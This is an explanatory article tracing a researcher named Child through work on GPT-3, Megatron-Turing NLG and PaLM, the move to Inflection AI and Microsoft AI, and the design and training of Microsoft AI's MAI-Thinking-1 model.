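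"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, lists Child fifteenth of 31 authors. Its contributions section credits Child and Mark Chen with "an early version of our model-parallel strategy", and Child and Scott Gray with the model's sparse attention.

Model parallelism means splitting one model across several processors. GPT-3 requires it because its parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than ten times the memory of each V100 graphics processor OpenAI used to train it. The first entry covers only "early" work, and a separate entry credits seven other people with implementing the large-scale models, the training infrastructure and the model-parallel strategies. Child is not among the four people who ran the pre-training experiments or the ten who wrote the paper. Dario Amodei designed and led the research, and Radford had first shown that language models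 can learn from a few examples.

GPT-3 also followed the 2020 advice on compute, with fewer than two tokens of text per parameter. Pearce and Song give a version of the Chinchilla formula that the research group Epoch AI refitted. By that formula, the best use of GPT-3's training compute would have been a model of about 53 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. The expected loss is only slightly lower, at 1.99 instead of 2.01, and the figures are rough because GPT-3 had different training data. The greater benefit is that the model would have been less than a third of the size and needed much less compute to run.

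### Megatron-Turing NLG

The next model, Megatron-Turing NLG, went further in the same direction, with 530 billion parameters trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. It was a joint project, named after two earlier models, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing NLG. Microsoft announced it in October 2021 as the largest model of its kind, and the paper followed in January 2022.

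Much of that paper is about fitting the model into memory. Smith and colleagues count 20 bytes per parameter during training: 6 for the weight, 6 for its gradient and 8 for the running averages that the training method keeps. That makes about 10.6 terabytes. Each of the NVIDIA A100 processors they used has 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model would fill more than 130 of them. The team combined two ways of splitting the model to spread each copy over 280.

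Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. The team split the 105 layers into 35 stages of three and ran each stage on its own server, which passed its results to the next. Tensor parallelism divides the layers themselves, so that several processors each do part of the same matrix multiplication. The eight processors in each server shared its three layers this way, so the 35 stages used 280 processors. Tensor parallelism requires constant communication, so the team kept it within a server, where connections are fastest. Pipeline stages exchange much less data and can run on separate servers.

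An assembly line wastes time while it fills and empties. If all the training examples in a step moved through together, 34 of the 35 stages would stand idle at any moment. The system therefore cuts them into small groups that follow one another, and the share of time spent working is:

efficiency = M / (M + P − 1)

M is the number of groups and P is the number of stages. On 2,240 processors, enough for eight copies of the model, each copy handled 240 of the 1,920 text sequences in a step. If every group held one sequence, the efficiency would be 240 / 274, or about 88%. Adding more copies leaves fewer groups for each, which lowers the efficiency. The copies also have to exchange gradients after every step. Smith and colleagues found that these two effects together limited the speedup to 35% with 50% more processors.

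The model beat GPT-3 on most tests, though often by a small margin. The table compares the few-shot accuracy of both models with that of the best system trained specifically for each test.

| Test | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 79.3 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| PiQA (everyday physical tasks) | 82.3 | 83.2 | 90.1 |
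| RACE-h (school reading exams) | 46.8 | 47.9 | 91.4 |
| ANLI, second round (does one statement follow from another) | 34.0 | 39.6 | 51.4 |

HANS is a test built to catch models that judge how two sentences relate by the words they share. GPT-2 never scored much above the 50% expected from guessing, no matter how many examples the team put in the prompt. Megatron-Turing NLG scored 52% without examples and 73% with them.

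Child is twelfth of the 20 authors. The paper marks Shaden Smith and Mostofa Patwary as equal contributors but doesn't describe what each author did, so Child's share is unknown. Child may have joined the project because the early work on model parallelism for GPT-3 would have been useful experience, but this is a guess.

### PaLM

PaLM, which Google presented in April 2022, was slightly larger, with 540 billion parameters. Google trained it on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips. With only a few examples in the prompt, it outperformed fine-tuned systems on a range of multi-step reasoning problems, and it beat the average human score on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The paper later appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

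The dblp database lists Child 53rd among the PaLM paper's 67 authors. Child's homepage describes the work on PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG as applying earlier techniques "on larger supercomputers". This suggests that Child worked on training at scale, but it does not identify a particular task on either model.

### Credit for the scaling laws and GPT-3

Child co-authored the scaling-laws and GPT-3 papers, but their contribution statements credit other people with the two ideas that made them famous. They credit Kaplan and McCandlish with the scaling laws, and Radford with the first demonstration of few-shot learning. Child's credited work was engineering shared with colleagues. It included fast Transformer code for the scaling-laws paper, and the sparse attention layers and an early scheme for splitting the model for GPT-3. Of these, only sparse attention came from research that Child had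 led.

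## Inflection AI and Microsoft AI in company records and the press

Child moved from Google to the start-up Inflection AI in April 2022, the month Google presented PaLM. The best evidence is a CNBC story on NBC Connecticut's site, which calls Child and Maarten Bosma "former Google Brain researchers" and cites LinkedIn for the date. Google Brain was Google's deep-learning research group, and Bosma also co-wrote the PaLM paper. The story doesn't give a job title for either of them.

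CNBC's story came out on 16 May 2022, according to the copy in Mammoth Times, *The co-founders of DeepMind and LinkedIn have raised $225 million* (2022). A day later, The Decoder's *Inflection raises $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, and others for generative AI* (2022) listed the same new staff as people "said to have joined", so it probably relied on CNBC and adds little evidence. An earlier CNBC story, which NBC South Florida ran in March, covers Inflection's first hires from Google and Meta but doesn't mention Child, which is consistent with an April arrival.

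The May story is also the strongest evidence that Child worked at Google. If he did, he held the Google and NVIDIA jobs within the same period of about seventeen months, so both were probably short.

### Pi and the Inflection models

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection early in 2022. Suleyman, the chief executive, had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind. Simonyan, the chief scientist, had led the team that scaled up deep learning there. Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. Suleyman announced an "AI-first consumer products company" on the website of Greylock, the venture capital firm where he and Hoffman were partners. The founders hired mainly from DeepMind, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

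In May 2022 CNBC could not determine who had invested the first $225 million in Inflection AI. The company later named Microsoft among the investors, which means Microsoft had backed Inflection for about two years before hiring its staff. Inflection raised another $1.3 billion in June 2023, at a valuation of $4 billion according to The Decoder, and planned a cluster of 22,000 NVIDIA H100 processors. Fortune (2023) attributed the attention Inflection attracted partly to its founders' reputations and partly to its funding.

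Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. It designed Pi for friendly, supportive conversation more than for tasks such as coding. The company published few details of how it built the models behind Pi, but it did compare their training compute with that of rival models.

| Model | Announced | Training compute, according to Inflection | Performance, according to Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
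| Inflection-1 | June 2023 | About 4% of GPT-4's | About 72% of GPT-4's average score |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | About 10²⁵ operations, in the same class as Google's PaLM 2 Large | Ahead of PaLM 2 Large on most tests |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | 40% of GPT-4's | Over 94% of GPT-4's average score |

When Inflection AI launched Inflection-1, it claimed that the model was the best of those trained with no more compute than PaLM. Inflection-2 took roughly thirty times as much compute as GPT-3 and four times as much as PaLM. These estimates use the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM, which Google trained on 780 billion tokens.

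The percentages for GPT-4 are less reliable. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, so Inflection must have relied on an estimate. A ratio of scores can also make a gap look smaller than it is. If one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 85%, the second has 94% of the first's score but makes 50% more errors.

### The deal of March 2024

On 19 March 2024, twelve days after the launch of Inflection-2.5, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan to set up a division called Microsoft AI. Most of Inflection's staff went with them. The company had about 70 employees that year, according to the encyclopedia article *Inflection AI*.

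Microsoft paid a reported $650 million in the deal but did not buy Inflection, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. About $620 million was reportedly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and roughly $30 million was for Inflection's agreement to waive its legal rights over the hiring. Fortune (2024) called the arrangement "highly unusual" and cited a Forbes report that Microsoft was taking no equity and that no intellectual property was changing hands. This is compatible with the licence, which lets Microsoft use the models while Inflection still owns them.

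Investors kept their shares in Inflection and were also due $1.10 or $1.50 for every dollar they had invested. The two funding rounds totaled about $1.5 billion, so repaying everyone at even the lower rate would have cost nearly $1.7 billion. Microsoft's payment could not have covered that, and Inflection also planned to use its remaining cash. The company continued under a new chief executive, Sean White, and shifted its focus away from the consumer version of Pi.

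On 4 September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection counted as a merger under UK law, although hiring a rival's staff does not normally require a merger regulator's approval. The CMA reasoned that the team, its know-how and a licence to use what it had built together made up a business, which Microsoft had acquired. It cleared the deal after a first-stage investigation because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Pi had very few users in the UK, and the CMA did not consider Inflection a strong competitor in developing models. The decision did not affect the people who had moved, but it established that the CMA can review such a deal even when nobody buys any shares.

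### Limits on Microsoft's own models

The new division took over consumer products such as the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistants, which ran largely on OpenAI's models. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and their contract restricted what Microsoft could build itself. Suleyman said in November 2025 that the contract had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) on its own and had capped how much compute it could use to train a model.

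Microsoft AI released its own model under those terms in August 2025, MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100 processors. In October, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement that let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners. The agreement kept compute limits only for work that used OpenAI's technology. In November, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team within Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist.

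The team's first large reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, followed in June 2026 as one of seven models that Microsoft unveiled around its Build conference. Tech Brew's *Microsoft wants the spotlight* calls the seven Microsoft's first in-house models, but MAI-1-preview came earlier, and Microsoft had built Turing NLG and co-developed Megatron-Turing NLG years before that.

### How Microsoft AI built MAI-Thinking-1

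MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture of experts, a design in which many layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. According to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), each of these layers has 512 experts and sends each token to eight of them. The model has 962 billion parameters but uses only about 35 billion for any one token, so it can store a great deal without needing much arithmetic to run.

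The team pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens and added 3.55 trillion in later stages, for a total of nearly a thousand tokens per active parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Microsoft AI puts the compute-optimal range for this design at around 100 to 200, and deliberately went well past it to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. By the six-operations rule, the training on text took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. This is less than Inflection reported for Inflection-2 in 2023, though the estimate excludes the later reinforcement learning.

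The team chose the design with a method that descends from the scaling laws of 2020. It trained a "ladder" of models of increasing size and fitted a curve to their losses:

L = A · C^−α + E

L and C are again the loss and the training compute, and A, α and E are fitted constants, with E corresponding to the constant in the Chinchilla formula. To judge a new design, the team trained it, noted its loss, and used the curve to find how much compute the old design would need to reach the same loss. The efficiency gain is that amount divided by the compute the new design used, so a value above 1 means the new design is more efficient. Repeating the test with larger models on the ladder matters because many improvements shrink as models grow.

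In one test, Microsoft AI compared its design, which alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, with putting experts in every layer. Putting experts in every layer had an efficiency gain of 0.94 when the team counted arithmetic, which is close to a tie, but only 0.73 when it measured time. The alternating design could therefore reach the same loss in 73% of the time. Child's Sparse Transformers had shown a similar gap between arithmetic and time.

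The attention layers also resemble that earlier work. Five layers with a 512-token sliding window alternate with one layer of full attention. Microsoft AI attributes the ratio to Google's Gemma 3 and cites Longformer, a 2020 model, for local attention. It doesn't cite Sparse Transformers, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Child worked on the attention layers.

Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models in pre-training and did not train on the outputs of other companies' models, a common shortcut called distillation. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The team trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into a single model.

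The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), the SWE-Bench Pro score is level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred the Microsoft model's answers to those of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

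It did much worse on MRCR, which tests counting and copying over long texts, scoring 60% against a best result of 95%. The team found that training on a thousand examples raised a much smaller model's score above 90% without any sign of a more general improvement, and stopped prioritizing the test. That is a fair reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't explain why other developers' models do so much better on it.

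Microsoft AI says its aim is "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that serves people and stays under human control. When training the model, it penalised both unsafe answers and needless refusals, weighting each by the harm it could do. Microsoft released the model to developers as a public preview in August 2026.

### Child's place at Microsoft

None of this work lists Child as a contributor. The technical report is signed "The Microsoft AI Team" and has no contributions section. Its bibliography lists Child as a co-author of the papers on GPT-2, the scaling laws, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM. Microsoft's announcement of March 2024 named Suleyman and Simonyan but no other staff from Inflection.

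The only evidence that Child went to Microsoft is therefore Child's own undated homepage. The claim is easy to believe, since most of Inflection's staff made the same move, but the page does not describe a role or show whether Child was still there in late 2026.

The articles that name Child do not quote any views of Child's on scaling, the pace of AI progress or safety.
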